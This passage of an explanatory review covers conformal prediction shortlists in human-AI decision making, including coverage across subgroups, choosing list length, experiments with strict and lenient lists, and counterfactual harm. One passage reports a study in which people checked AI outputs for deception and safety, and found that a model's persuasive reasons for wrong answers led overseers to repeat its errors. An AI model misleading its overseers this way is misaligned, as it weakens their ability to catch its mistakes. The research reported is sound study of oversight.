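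The same pattern appears in real data. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that, on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, standard lists reached the overall target but had lower coverage in several clinically important groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports the pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, where the method produces ranges rather than lists. Coverage was too high for the easily predicted majority and too low for high-risk patients, and the two errors cancelled out in the average.

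Shortlists can similarly leave out rare answers more often than the overall error rate suggests. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, built lists for photographs of 1,081 plant species, many of them rare. With a target of including the right species 90 per cent of the time, the standard lists contained an average of 1.57 species, but for 421 species the right name was on the list less than half the time. If clinicians must choose from a shortlist, they can seldom make a diagnosis that is usually left off it, however well they know the disease.

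The obvious remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each answer, using only past cases with that answer. When Ding and colleagues tried this, no species fell below 50 per cent coverage, but the average list grew to 780 names. The lists grew because the position formula requires at least nine past cases of a species at a 10 per cent error target. A species with fewer has no cut-off, so it goes on every list.

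A compromise is to divide the model's probability for each answer by that answer's frequency. If one fever patient in 200 has leptospirosis, a probability of 0.06 is low but still twelve times the disease's frequency. With this adjustment, the average plant list had 2.57 names, and the number of species with coverage below 50 per cent fell from 421 to 180.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. A hospital can ask for 90 per cent coverage in groups it names in advance, if it has enough past cases from each, but it can't promise 90 per cent coverage for each individual patient.

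### Why the best list is neither long nor short

High coverage alone does not make a good list, since a list of all sixteen diagnoses has perfect coverage and helps nobody. Under a strict shortlist the clinician can be right only if the correct answer is on the list, so

accuracy = coverage × chance of a right pick when the answer is on the list.

Shortening the list lowers the first factor and usually raises the second. With invented figures for the clinician and the sixteen diagnoses, the result might look like this:

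| Diagnoses on the list | Coverage | Right picks when the answer is on the list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| Eight | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.833 |
| Three | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.884 |
| One | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.850 |

The top row shows the clinician alone, and the bottom row shows the model alone. A clinician choosing from a list of three does better than either, which is called complementarity, and never has to judge when to trust the model.

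Part of the rise in the third column would happen even if a shorter list didn't help the clinician. The patients whose diagnosis drops off a shorter list tend to be hard cases that the clinician would often have misdiagnosed anyway, so the remaining patients are easier to diagnose. The accuracy column avoids this effect because it includes every patient, even those whose diagnosis is missing from the list.

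A lenient shortlist adds a second term to the formula:

accuracy = coverage × right picks when the answer is on the list + (1 − coverage) × right picks when it is not.

Suppose the list of three gets an "Other" button, and clinicians use it to give the correct diagnosis in 30 per cent of the cases where the list omits it. That adds 2.1 points to overall accuracy. But clinicians will sometimes use the button when the correct diagnosis is on the list. If that lowers their success rate in those cases from 95 to 92 per cent, overall accuracy falls by 2.8 points, which is more than the button added. The list contains the correct diagnosis about 13 times as often as it omits it, so the button improves accuracy only if clinicians' success rate when the diagnosis is missing is more than 13 times the drop in their success rate when it is listed.

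The designer therefore loses control of the result, and theory is of little help in predicting how clinicians will use the button. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a conformal list is not well defined, because the list contains the plausible answers but doesn't show how plausible each one is. Experiments, which the next section covers, are therefore needed to find out whether the button helps or harms real people.

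The best length also depends on how accurate the model is compared with the expert. Suppose the model gives its two leading diagnoses accurate probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. A list with only the first is right 60 per cent of the time. Adding the second helps only if the clinician is more than twice as likely to pick it when it is right as when the first is right. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.03, the clinician has to be more than 31 times as likely. Few people can discriminate that well, so as the model becomes more accurate relative to the expert, the best list shrinks towards one option and the strict shortlist becomes automation.

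In simulations by Straitouri and colleagues, the weaker the expert, the less a shortlist improved on the accuracy of the model alone. With ten options and a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, simulated experts who on their own were right 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time reached 91, 93, 95 and 98 per cent with the best lists. Better experts generally did best with longer lists.

These averages can hide broken-leg cases, in which the clinician knows an important fact that the patient's record lacks. A clinician who has just heard about the floodwater might easily pass the 31-to-1 test for that patient, but what she heard doesn't change a list built from the record.

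### Finding the best length

A designer who knew the third column of the table could pick the best list directly. One of the two main methods for finding that list calculates the column from a theory of how people choose, and the other learns it from people using the system. Both have a manageable number of rules to compare, because the cut-off is always one of the past scores. With 500 past cases, there are at most 500 different cut-offs.

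In their 2022 method, Straitouri and colleagues start from a record of the expert's unaided mistakes. Suppose that when patients have typhoid, a clinician choosing from all sixteen diagnoses says typhoid 50 per cent of the time, malaria 20, leptospirosis 15, dengue 10 and something else 5. The method assumes that a shorter list leaves the proportions among the remaining options unchanged, an assumption economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On a list of malaria, dengue and typhoid, the chance of a right pick is then

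50 / (50 + 20 + 10) = 62.5 per cent.

The designer repeats this for a set of past cases, counting zero when the true answer is missing, and averages the results for each cut-off. The designer then subtracts a margin for estimation error and chooses the cut-off with the best average.

The assumption may well be wrong. A clinician who can no longer choose leptospirosis might switch to malaria every time, and the shorter list would then not help typhoid patients at all. The researchers simulated the extreme case, in which removing wrong answers helps only when the right answer is the only one left. The simulated experts still did better with highly accurate models, because many of the lists contained only the right answer.

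They also tested the method on photographs in ten everyday categories, with simulated experts based on people's labelling errors. The people averaged 94.7 per cent accuracy alone, and the three models scored between 92.8 and 96.4. With the method's lists, the simulated experts reached 98.7 to 99.0 per cent, compared with 96.7 to 98.0 with the best fixed-length lists. Lists that are longer in hard cases and shorter in easy ones seem useful, but this test did not have real people choose from them.

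Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez later built a system that doesn't rely on the theory of choice. It tries different cut-offs on real decisions, records which answers turn out to be right, and gradually drops the cut-offs that do badly. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying to play them. The expected number of right answers lost by not using the best cut-off from the start is called the regret.

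Trying each of the hundreds of cut-offs often enough would take a long time. The researchers speed up the search with an assumption, in a weaker and a stronger form, about how people respond to shorter lists.

*Interventional monotonicity*, the weaker form, means that across cases the model does not distinguish, experts are on average at least as likely to be right with a shorter list as with a longer one that contains all the same options, provided the correct answer is on both.

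*Counterfactual monotonicity* describes how one expert's choice in one case would change if the list changed and everything else stayed the same. If she picked the correct answer from a list, she would also have picked it from any shorter version that still contained it. If she missed it although it was on the list, she would also have missed it on any longer version.

Counterfactual monotonicity implies interventional monotonicity, but not the reverse. Suppose 70 of 100 clinicians recognise typhoid on a list of five diagnoses and 80 do so on a list of three, which is consistent with interventional monotonicity. But perhaps five of the 70 succeeded only because seeing leptospirosis on the longer list prompted them to ask another question, and they would have failed with the shorter one. Counterfactual monotonicity is then false for those five, even though the average improves because 15 others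 succeed only with the shorter list.

Under the stronger form, a single answer is very informative. For example, seven candidate cut-offs might give a typhoid patient lists of one to seven diagnoses, with typhoid ranked third. The system shows the middle list, which has four diagnoses.

If the clinician picks typhoid, she would also have picked it from the list of three. The lists of one and two don't contain typhoid, so she would have failed with those. Her one answer therefore gives the results for four of the seven lists, and the results for the three longer ones remain unknown.

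If she misses typhoid, she would also have missed it on the lists of five, six and seven. The lists of one and two fail as before, so only the result for the list of three is unknown. If typhoid had been sixth, the list of four and every shorter one would have failed whatever she did.

Each answer settles roughly half or more of the candidates, and the system then shows the next patient's clinician the middle remaining candidate. This gives a result for all seven candidates after three patients instead of seven, and for 127 after seven patients instead of 127.

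Let m be the number of cut-offs, t the number of decisions so far and T the planned total. Up to a constant factor, the regret of a standard search is at most

√(m × t × log T),

and that of the new search is at most

√(t × log m × log T).

Increasing the number of cut-offs from 100 to 10,000 makes the first bound ten times as large, but the second only about 1.4 times as large. Both searches require the correct answer after each decision. This is realistic when a laboratory confirms a diagnosis the following week, but a firm has no realistic way to learn how an applicant it never hired would have performed.

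Only the interventional form can be tested. A researcher can randomly assign lists of different lengths and compare how often people are right. The results of the pair's study of paid online participants supported this form, except on very easy images. Testing the counterfactual form would require the same person to see the same case twice, with no memory of the first time. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) therefore advises caution about relying on the counterfactual form when the stakes are high.

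The search may work even if the assumption that people choose more accurately from shorter lists containing the correct option isn't exactly true. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shuffled their participants' right and wrong answers among the lists that contained the correct option, which removed any advantage of shorter lists. Even when they did this for every image, one version of their search chose a cut-off that gave an accuracy only 3.8 per cent below the best available.

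For sequences of decisions, as in the wildfire game, Straitouri and colleagues relied on smoothness instead of monotonicity. The small random term in their formula makes each list's probability change gradually as the designer adjusts the permitted distance from the best action, so similar distances give similar average scores. The search tries the middle of each interval of distances, discards the intervals that do clearly worse, and splits the rest in half.

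### Lists that leave out the likeliest answer

Both methods look for the best cut-off, but a cut-off can only produce lists that start with the model's top choice and continue down the ranking. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that the most accurate list may not have this form.

Their example, put in clinical terms, has three diagnoses: malaria with probability 0.40, dengue with 0.35 and typhoid with 0.25. The clinician can't recognise malaria and guesses at random when a patient has it. She mistakes 40 per cent of dengue and typhoid patients for malaria patients, but never confuses dengue with typhoid. With all three diagnoses on the list, she is right 49 per cent of the time, which is the best any cut-off can achieve. If the list contains only dengue and typhoid, she is right about every patient who has either, and her overall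 accuracy rises to 60 per cent.

The best list therefore leaves out malaria, the most likely disease. That would be hard to defend to the 40 per cent of patients who have malaria, all of whom would be misdiagnosed. But it shows that the best options to list depend on which diseases the expert confuses as well as on the probabilities the model assigns.

Finding such lists is difficult in general. With sixteen diagnoses, a computer can check all 65,535 possible lists, but with a hundred there are more than 10³⁰. De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. They also prove that it is hard even to get reliably close to the best accuracy.

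Instead they propose a greedy method, which adds one option at a time. It takes the model's top k diagnoses and keeps adding whichever gives the highest estimated accuracy, until it has used all k. It repeats this for every k and keeps the best list it has built. Each round ends with the full top k, so the method considers every list that a cut-off could have produced, and its final list never has a lower estimated accuracy than any of those. It can still miss the best list. In the malaria example, it adds malaria first, never removes it, and ends up with the same 49 per cent.

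In simulations the greedy method usually did better than that. The researchers used the recorded errors of people who had labelled distorted photographs in sixteen categories. On the most distorted photographs, the simulated expert was right 60.3 per cent of the time alone, 86.0 per cent with the best conformal lists and 87.4 per cent with the greedy ones. On the least distorted, the two kinds of list tied at 95.7 per cent.

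The gains were larger in artificial tasks with weak experts. In one task, the model was right 70 per cent of the time and the expert 38 per cent. Accuracy rose from 73 per cent with the best conformal lists to 78 per cent with the greedy ones. In lists from one such task, the greedy ones were longer on average, but two to three times less likely to pair the right answer with the one the expert most often confused it with. These comparisons favour the greedy method because it used the exact formula that generated the simulated expert's choices. A hospital would have to estimate that formula from its clinicians' past mistakes.

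### When some mistakes cost more than others

Accuracy treats every wrong answer alike, although sending a pneumonia patient home is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out how software should choose an action when all it has is a list with known coverage. For each action, they calculate the highest expected loss that is compatible with that coverage:

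worst loss on the list + α × (worst loss off the list − worst loss on the list).

The second term counts only if it is positive. The best action is the one with the lowest total.

One test uses chest X-rays with four possible findings. In its harsher version, the penalty for doing nothing is 0 if the lungs are normal and up to 100 if they are not, while the penalty for further testing is 6 if the lungs are normal and at most 3 otherwise. Suppose "normal" is the only finding on the list. If the list misses the truth 5 per cent of the time, the total penalty is 5 for doing nothing and 6 for testing, so the patient goes home. If it misses 10 per cent of the time, the total for doing nothing rises to 10 and the patient gets the test, even though the list contains no disease.

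In this version the rule, with lists designed for it, almost eliminated the worst possible choices for patients with a disease, while an earlier rule that considered only the findings on the list did not. With milder penalties, the new rule still made fewer of these choices but had a slightly higher average loss. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) extends the approach to cases that arrive one after another, adjusting the size of the lists as it goes so that the long-run error rate approaches its target.

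No people made choices in the X-ray test, and the lists that Wang and Dobriban design would make poor strict shortlists. Each list contains the findings for which the software's chosen action would cause a loss no greater than some limit, so it leaves off the findings for which that action would cause the greatest loss. The software accounts for those findings through the second term, but a clinician restricted to the list could not choose them.

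*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) applies error penalties to something closer to a clinician's shortlist. Its method sorts patients into Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism and healthy controls. A list of one, two or three options receives a penalty of 0, 0.5 or 1, plus the penalty for the least harmful option on the list, given the patient's true condition. A second diagnosis is added only if it lowers the expected penalty for error by more than 0.5, so a dangerous condition can be listed at a lower probability than a harmless one. But counting only the least harmful option assumes that the clinician will always pick it. In the accuracy formula, this sets the chance of a right pick to 1 at every list length, so the small penalty for each extra option has to account for all the mistakes a longer list might cause.

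## Experiments that forced people to choose from a shortlist

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez ran the most direct test of whether an "Other" button makes a shortlist better or worse, asking people to label pictures with and without the button. They recruited 2,751 members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and collected 194,407 answers, about 70 per person. The pictures showed everyday objects and animals, which people can recognise without training.

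### Strict and lenient lists for noisy pictures

The pictures came from ImageNet16H, a public set of 1,200 photographs in sixteen categories such as chair, clock, truck and bear. Each photograph comes in four versions with different amounts of visual noise, and the researchers chose a level at which people sometimes make mistakes. Participants without help were right 76.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.8 per cent for the model, an image-recognition network called VGG-19.

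For every photograph, the researchers worked out each list that a cut-off on the model's scores could produce. This gave 19,200 combinations of photograph and list, an average of sixteen lists per photograph. The questionnaires covered every combination in both a strict and a lenient version, so the researchers could later calculate how accurate people were at any cut-off.

People were more accurate with strict lists at every competitive cut-off. The paper plots the results as two curves but doesn't give the size of the gap in its text. In a later paper, Straitouri and colleagues count the experiment among those that achieved complementarity, which would mean that people with strict lists were more accurate than both the model (84.8 per cent) and people working alone (76.0 per cent). The curves meet only at extreme cut-offs, where many lists are empty. When a list was empty, participants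 in both versions chose from all sixteen categories, so the button made no difference.

The comparison is mostly sound because both versions used the same photographs, model and lists. But participants in the two versions read different instructions and consent forms, and the paper doesn't report assigning people to a version at random, so one group may have been a little more skilled or careful than the other. The study also had no version in which people saw only the model's best answer and could override it, so it doesn't show how either kind of shortlist compares with ordinary advice.

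The evidence for interventional monotonicity, the assumption that shorter lists make choosing easier, comes from the same data. The researchers sorted the photographs into five groups by how often people got them right, and looked only at lists that contained the right answer. Both the more accurate and the less accurate half of the participants did better with shorter lists, except on the easier photographs. Part of this pattern could come from differences between the photographs, because a short list contains the right answer only if the model ranked that answer near the top. Photographs for which the model did so may also be easier for people, even within one group.

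The 2022 method chooses a cut-off by predicting people's choices from a theory. The new search found cut-offs from people's actual answers, and these gave higher accuracy, so people evidently didn't choose quite as the theory assumes.

### Why the button lowered accuracy

In the lenient version, cases where the list contained the right answer but the participant still got it wrong consistently outnumbered cases where the list omitted the right answer and the participant found it anyway. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez conclude that this is why lenient lists did worse.

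This doesn't follow, because the second count includes people who stayed on the list and picked the wrong option. Taking away the button would not have stopped them. Suppose 1,000 people each label a picture with a lenient list, and the right answer is on the list for 900 of them. With invented figures, the results might be:

| What the person does when the button is there | People | Right with the button | Right without it |
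|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the right answer from the list | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Picks a wrong answer although the right one is listed | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the list although the right answer is on it | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Leaves a list that omits the right answer, and finds it | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gets it wrong when the list omits the right answer | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 810 |

By the researchers' reasoning, the two counts, 20 and 100, should favour the strict list, but the lenient list produces ten more right answers. The button lets 20 people reach a right answer they would otherwise have missed. Another 20 use it and answer wrongly, but only ten of them would have chosen correctly if they had been unable to leave the list.

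The useful comparison is therefore between the number of people who get the right answer only because of the button and the number who use it to leave a list from which they would have picked correctly. The paper doesn't report the second number. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez have published their data, so someone could at least count how often participants left a list that contained the right answer. It would be harder to find out whether the button also changed how people used the list, for example by making them compare its options less carefully.

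None of this undermines the main result, which rests on the measured accuracy of the two versions. But the explanation for the result matters when applying it to doctors or buyers. In this experiment, the participants and the model were given the same noisy picture. Participants pressed "Other" when the picture looked like something else to them, and the model was usually better at judging what it showed.

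The clinician who has heard about the floodwater, by contrast, has private information that leads her to leave the list in one of the cases where leaving is most likely to help. If most uses of the button were like hers, people could easily do worse with the strict list than with the lenient one. An experiment could test this by giving some participants a relevant fact that the model lacks and comparing strict and lenient lists, but the picture study did not do this.

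The model's age also matters, though probably in the opposite direction. VGG-19 dates from the mid-2010s. A better network would omit the right answer from fewer lists of the same length, so people would have fewer omissions to correct with the button.

The researchers recommend further studies with specialists such as doctors, which they note would be expensive. Their own study cost £7,150 and paid participants £9 an hour. The same number of answers at a doctor's hourly rate would cost many times more, which helps explain why most studies in this literature ask members of the public to name objects in photographs.

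### A firefighting game with some moves blocked

In the wildfire study by Straitouri and colleagues, participants made a series of decisions, each affecting the next, rather than single choices. The 1,600 participants, also from Prolific, played ten games each. The game shows a forest as a grid of 100 squares, some on fire. On each turn the player puts out one burning square, and then the fire may spread to neighbouring squares, more easily where the trees are dense. A burning square left alone burns out after three turns. The score is the number of healthy squares left when the fire is over.

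An AI agent, trained on 150,000 practice games, scored every burning square on how useful it would be to put it out. The system then faded the squares that scored too far below the best one, and the player could not click on them. The researchers tested about 40 settings for how far below was allowed and collected 400 games at each. Each participant played at several settings.

At the best setting, the players' reward was 29.65 per cent higher than that of people playing freely and 2.31 per cent higher than the agent's. The reward is negative and falls with each square that catches fire, so the first gain seems to mean that about 30 per cent fewer squares caught fire.

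If an unaided player loses 40 squares, the agent alone on that reading loses about 28.8, and a player with the best setting loses about 28.1. The agent therefore achieves nearly all of the improvement over unaided play by itself, and the person saves about another two thirds of a square per game.

That is still complementarity, and the researchers found the difference statistically significant. The difference may be slightly overstated, because they picked the best of about 40 settings and measured its advantage on the same games. But several settings beat the agent, so the result is less likely to be due to one lucky setting.

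The players made a small contribution even though they had no private information. The paper motivates its system with cases where people know things the AI doesn't, such as a doctor who has talked to the patient, but in the game the agent scored moves using the same map the player saw. The players must have improved on the agent by choosing better among moves it rated almost equally. With private information, they might have added more, or they might have been blocked more often from a move they had good reason to make.

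The study can't show whether blocking moves is better than recommending them, because its comparison group played with no help at all. Fading a square both shows the player that the agent rates that square poorly and prevents the player from choosing it. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a third group who saw the same faded squares but could still click on them. If that group had done as well, the information would have been enough to produce the benefit without the restriction.

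A designer who wants to use such a system would also have to find the best setting. When the researchers tested their search method by replaying the recorded results, it got closer to the best setting than a method that used the same number of games to try 100 evenly spaced settings. One of the replays shown in the paper used 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played. Collecting that many outcomes is easy in a game but would be hard for a fire service.

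The search range includes both free play and near-automation, so the best setting does at least as well, on average, as the better of the two. If restriction doesn't help, a designer with enough data to find the best setting can discover this and leave people's choices unrestricted.

### Lists that people could ignore

Several other experiments have given people a shortlist but let them choose an answer outside it. They show how useful the lists are as advice, but none included a version in which people had to choose from the list, so they can't show how much the freedom to answer outside it helped or hurt.

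Babbar, Bhatt and Weller reported an early experiment in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022). Participants labelled small photographs from a standard collection with 100 categories, and saw either the model's single best answer or a conformal list. Those who saw lists reported more trust in the model and found it more useful. But each group had only 15 people, and Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) that this was probably too few to detect a difference in accuracy.

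*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared conformal lists with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal lists. Participants could answer outside either kind of list, so the result supports letting the length vary with the model's uncertainty, whether or not people have to choose from the list.

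The study by Zhang and colleagues was less favourable to conformal lists. Its 600 participants, again from Prolific, labelled 16 photographs each and could choose from all 1,000 categories. Each worked with one of four displays: no help, the model's best answer with its probability, its ten best answers with their probabilities, or a conformal list with a target coverage of 95 per cent.

Four of each person's photographs were ordinary, like those the model had learned from. The other twelve had heavy blur, snow or frost added by software, which made the model much less reliable.

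On the ordinary photographs, people with conformal lists were less accurate than people who saw the model's top answers. On the altered photographs they were more accurate, especially when the list was short. This pattern would make sense if a list is useful mainly as a warning that the model's best answer may be wrong. That answer was right for 82.5 per cent of ordinary photographs, so people who simply accepted it did well, and a longer list gave them more chances to choose wrongly. When the photographs no longer resembled the training data, the best answer was often wrong but could still have a reassuringly high probability. The conformal lists grew longer on these photographs, and in this study they still included the right answer at a good rate.

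When the researchers built lists for 25,000 ordinary photographs, more than half of the lists had at most one label, but about one in twenty had more than 60. People can't compare 60 options the way they compare three, and having to choose from such a long list would hardly restrict them.

Zhang and colleagues didn't restrict people to the list because they thought that even a list without the right answer might contain a clue to it. With 1,000 categories, many labels are closely related. If the list names four kinds of terrier and the dog is a fifth kind, a participant can infer from the list that they should look among the other terriers. The sixteen categories in the strict-and-lenient study are too broad for this to help much, since knowing that something isn't a truck or a car barely narrows down what it is.

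Diagnoses are probably more like the terriers. A list of malaria, dengue and typhoid suggests an infection common in the tropics, and could remind a clinician of leptospirosis, which isn't listed. If she has to choose from the list, she can't select it. This is another reason to be careful about applying the picture result to medicine.

The study also measured how much people valued each display by asking them at the end how much they would pay to use it again, up to $8, the most they could earn. The amounts were roughly the same for all the displays, and if anything people undervalued the conformal lists. Designers therefore can't tell from users' enthusiasm which kind of list improves decisions.

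### The top few answers from language models

The picture studies all used models that can only sort images into fixed categories. Two 2026 studies tested the same idea with language models, on harder and more varied questions. Both recruited members of the public through Prolific.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions that ranged from graduate-level science to long reading passages and conversations in which someone might be lying. They showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, each with a short explanation. The list was lenient because people then gave their own answer and did not have to choose one of the two. They did this only for questions on which the model had low confidence, and report results for 122 of them.

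These questions were hard for everyone. Individual participants answered 28.4 per cent correctly alone and 38.3 per cent with the two suggestions, while the model answered 37.7 per cent correctly. The assisted participants beat the model by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. When the researchers took the majority answer of several participants for each question, the suggestions helped less, raising accuracy from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent.

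The gain came mostly from questions the model had answered correctly. The paper's figures imply the following success rates for individual participants:

| Model's own answer | Participants alone | With the two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 44% | 61% |
| Wrong | 19% | 25% |

Only the increase in the first row was statistically significant. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The suggestions seemed to help most when they saved effort, for instance by giving participants something specific to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, participants sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion instead of checking it.

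Xu and colleagues did not test a strict list, and their results don't separate answers that came from the list from those that didn't, so a strict list might have done better or worse. When the model's answer was right, assisted participants still failed to give it about 39 per cent of the time. Some of them may have gone outside the list, and a restriction could have corrected some of those answers. But when the model was wrong, some participants who got the question right may have come up with the answer themselves, and a strict list would have blocked that answer unless it was the second suggestion.

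Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to stop people from just following the model's top-ranked answer. They showed up to three answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with a reason for each, and hid the model's ranking and confidence. Most of the 3,957 questions were about checking AI systems, such as whether a plan for a household robot was safe. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people.

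The list barely changed people's overall accuracy, which was 62.5 per cent without it and 61.7 per cent with it, but it had a large effect on which questions they got right. Their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on questions that the model answered wrongly when working alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it answered correctly. People who had seen the list made more of the same mistakes as the model, so they were less useful for catching its errors.

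Shi and colleagues ran the two conditions as separate studies and could not show that participants had joined them at random, so the list may not explain the whole difference. For some questions, the model could also search the web when it worked alone but not when it wrote the suggestions. Still, a fall of 16 points in the cases where human judgement matters most is hard to dismiss.

The details suggest that restriction would not have solved the problem. In one task, people chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant. When the model's top answer was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, those who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 16 per cent of the time. In another task, which asked whether an AI system's message was deceptive, the figure was 11 per cent. Both tasks had only two possible answers, so when both were on the list, restricting people to it would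 not have removed any options.

The reasons may have contributed to the problem. The picture studies showed only labels, so people had little to judge by except the picture. A language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer, and someone who finds the question difficult may judge the arguments instead of the question. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without the model's answer, or asking for their own judgement before they see any advice. Either might help people notice errors without restricting their options.

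## Cases the expert would have got right without the shortlist

A strict shortlist can raise accuracy overall and still cause mistakes. Suppose a clinician would have correctly diagnosed leptospirosis on her own, but the list offers only malaria, dengue and typhoid. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez use the term "counterfactual harm" for a wrong decision made with the system in a case the expert would have got right alone. They measure a system's harm as the share of all cases in which this happens.

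Nobody can directly observe the share of cases an expert would have got right without the shortlist. A hospital can record a clinician's decision with the list or without it, but not both for the same patient at the same moment.

A randomised trial doesn't settle how many patients the list harms either. If clinicians are right for 76 per cent of patients both with and without the list, it may have changed nothing, or it may have caused wrong diagnoses for 24 per cent of patients and right ones for another 24 per cent. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited trial data cannot distinguish such possibilities, except in special cases where outcomes never vary with the list or never vary without it.

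### Estimating harm from unaided decisions

The researchers now need an assumption about how people choose. The stronger one, counterfactual monotonicity, is that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list containing it. A clinician working alone chooses from the longest list, which has all sixteen diagnoses. If she is right alone, she would also be right with any shortlist that includes the answer, but she can't be right with one that omits it. Harm therefore occurs exactly when the expert would be right alone and the shortlist omits the answer.

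A hospital can count those cases from old records. With invented figures for 100 patients, the count might be:

| | Clinician right alone | Clinician wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| List contains the answer | 73 | 22 |
| List omits the answer | 3 | 2 |

The clinician alone diagnoses 76 patients correctly. The shortlist omits the correct diagnosis for five patients, including three she would have diagnosed correctly without it, so the rate of harm is 3 per cent.

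The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, is only that experts are on average at least as accurate with a shorter list that contains the answer. Researchers can test it, but they can learn much less about harm from it. For the 95 patients whose diagnosis is on the list, it implies that the clinician gets at least 73 right with the list and so at most 22 wrong. She could get 22 patients wrong with the list whom she would have diagnosed correctly alone, and get right the 22 she would have missed. Harm could then be as high as 3 + 22 = 25 per cent. It can't be lower than 3 per cent, because the three omissions are certain to cause harm.

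The range is wide because it doesn't use data on how people perform with the list. Suppose a trial finds that clinicians using the list are right for 88 patients in 100. Five of the 12 mistakes are unavoidable because the list omits the correct diagnosis, so the other seven are among patients whose diagnosis was listed. Harm is then at most 3 + 7 = 10 per cent. Kallus derives such bounds for trials in general and shows that they become tighter as researchers divide the cases more finely by known characteristics.

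### Keeping average harm below a limit

A designer who accepts the stronger assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, can use conformal risk control to choose lists that keep average harm below a set limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction, which limits how often lists omit the right answer. The extended method can limit the average of any bounded loss that never rises as lists get longer. Harm is such a loss under this assumption, because a longer list can only restore answers that a shorter one left out.

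The designer needs n past cases with the right answers and the decisions experts made alone. For each possible cut-off, the designer counts the cases in which the expert was right and the list would have omitted the answer. With a harm limit of α, a cut-off is acceptable if

(count + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next patient as harmed by the list, in case the past cases were unusually favourable. With 99 past cases, the count can be at most four if the limit is 5 per cent, and must be zero if it is 1 per cent. The designer can then pick the most accurate of the acceptable cut-offs. As with coverage, the guarantee holds only on average, and only if new patients resemble the earlier ones.

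The designer can make this calculation before any clinician uses a list, so the hospital can estimate the harm before exposing any patient to it. For this reason, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez start from decisions made without the system and consider what would have happened with it. This reverses an earlier definition in *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), which starts from decisions made with the system and compares them with what would have happened without it.

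The weaker assumption makes the calculation harder. As lists get longer, the first part of the upper bound falls because they omit fewer answers that the expert would have found, but the second part rises because they include more answers that she missed when working alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their procedure can fail badly when a loss can both rise and fall as the cut-off changes. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez therefore divide the limit between the two parts, for example 5 points for the first and 25 for the second, and accept only cut-offs that keep both parts within their limits. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more general approach, but a better way of controlling the upper bound wouldn't make the bound tighter.

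### The trade-off with accuracy

The researchers tested their method on the noisy pictures of everyday objects from the shortlist experiments. One data set held 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, which the researchers used to simulate how people would choose from lists made by five image-recognition models. The other held the answers that the 2,751 Prolific participants gave when shown lists. Neither group consisted of specialists.

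If counterfactual monotonicity holds, every cut-off that removed any options caused some harm. Longer lists omitted fewer right answers and caused less harm. On the noisiest pictures tested, a 1 per cent limit on harm ruled out the most accurate lists. On clearer pictures, high accuracy and low harm hardly conflicted.

The most accurate lists may have exceeded the limit only slightly. According to a note in the paper's appendix, the most accurate cut-offs had close to 1 per cent harm. The method also accepted cut-offs near the limit more often when it had more past cases. A designer with many past cases might therefore meet a limit of this size with little loss of accuracy.

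The results under the weaker assumption are much less encouraging. For one of the models, VGG-19, the upper bound on harm was about 23 per cent at every cut-off. It was 23 per cent even when the list contained all sixteen categories and so could not harm anyone. The table of 100 patients helps to explain why, because its upper bound can also be written as

24 − 2 + 3 = 25.

This bound is the clinician's own error rate, minus the share of cases where the shortlist omits the right answer and she would have missed it alone, plus the share where it omits the right answer and she would have found it. People labelling the noisy pictures alone were wrong about 23 per cent of the time, and the other two terms must have roughly cancelled out, so the bound mostly reflects how often unaided people make mistakes. A hospital whose clinicians were like these participants could not use it to guarantee harm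 below 20 per cent, let alone 1 per cent. The hospital would have to rely on counterfactual monotonicity, which it can't test, or run a trial with the lists to narrow the range.

### Harmed patients and rescued patients

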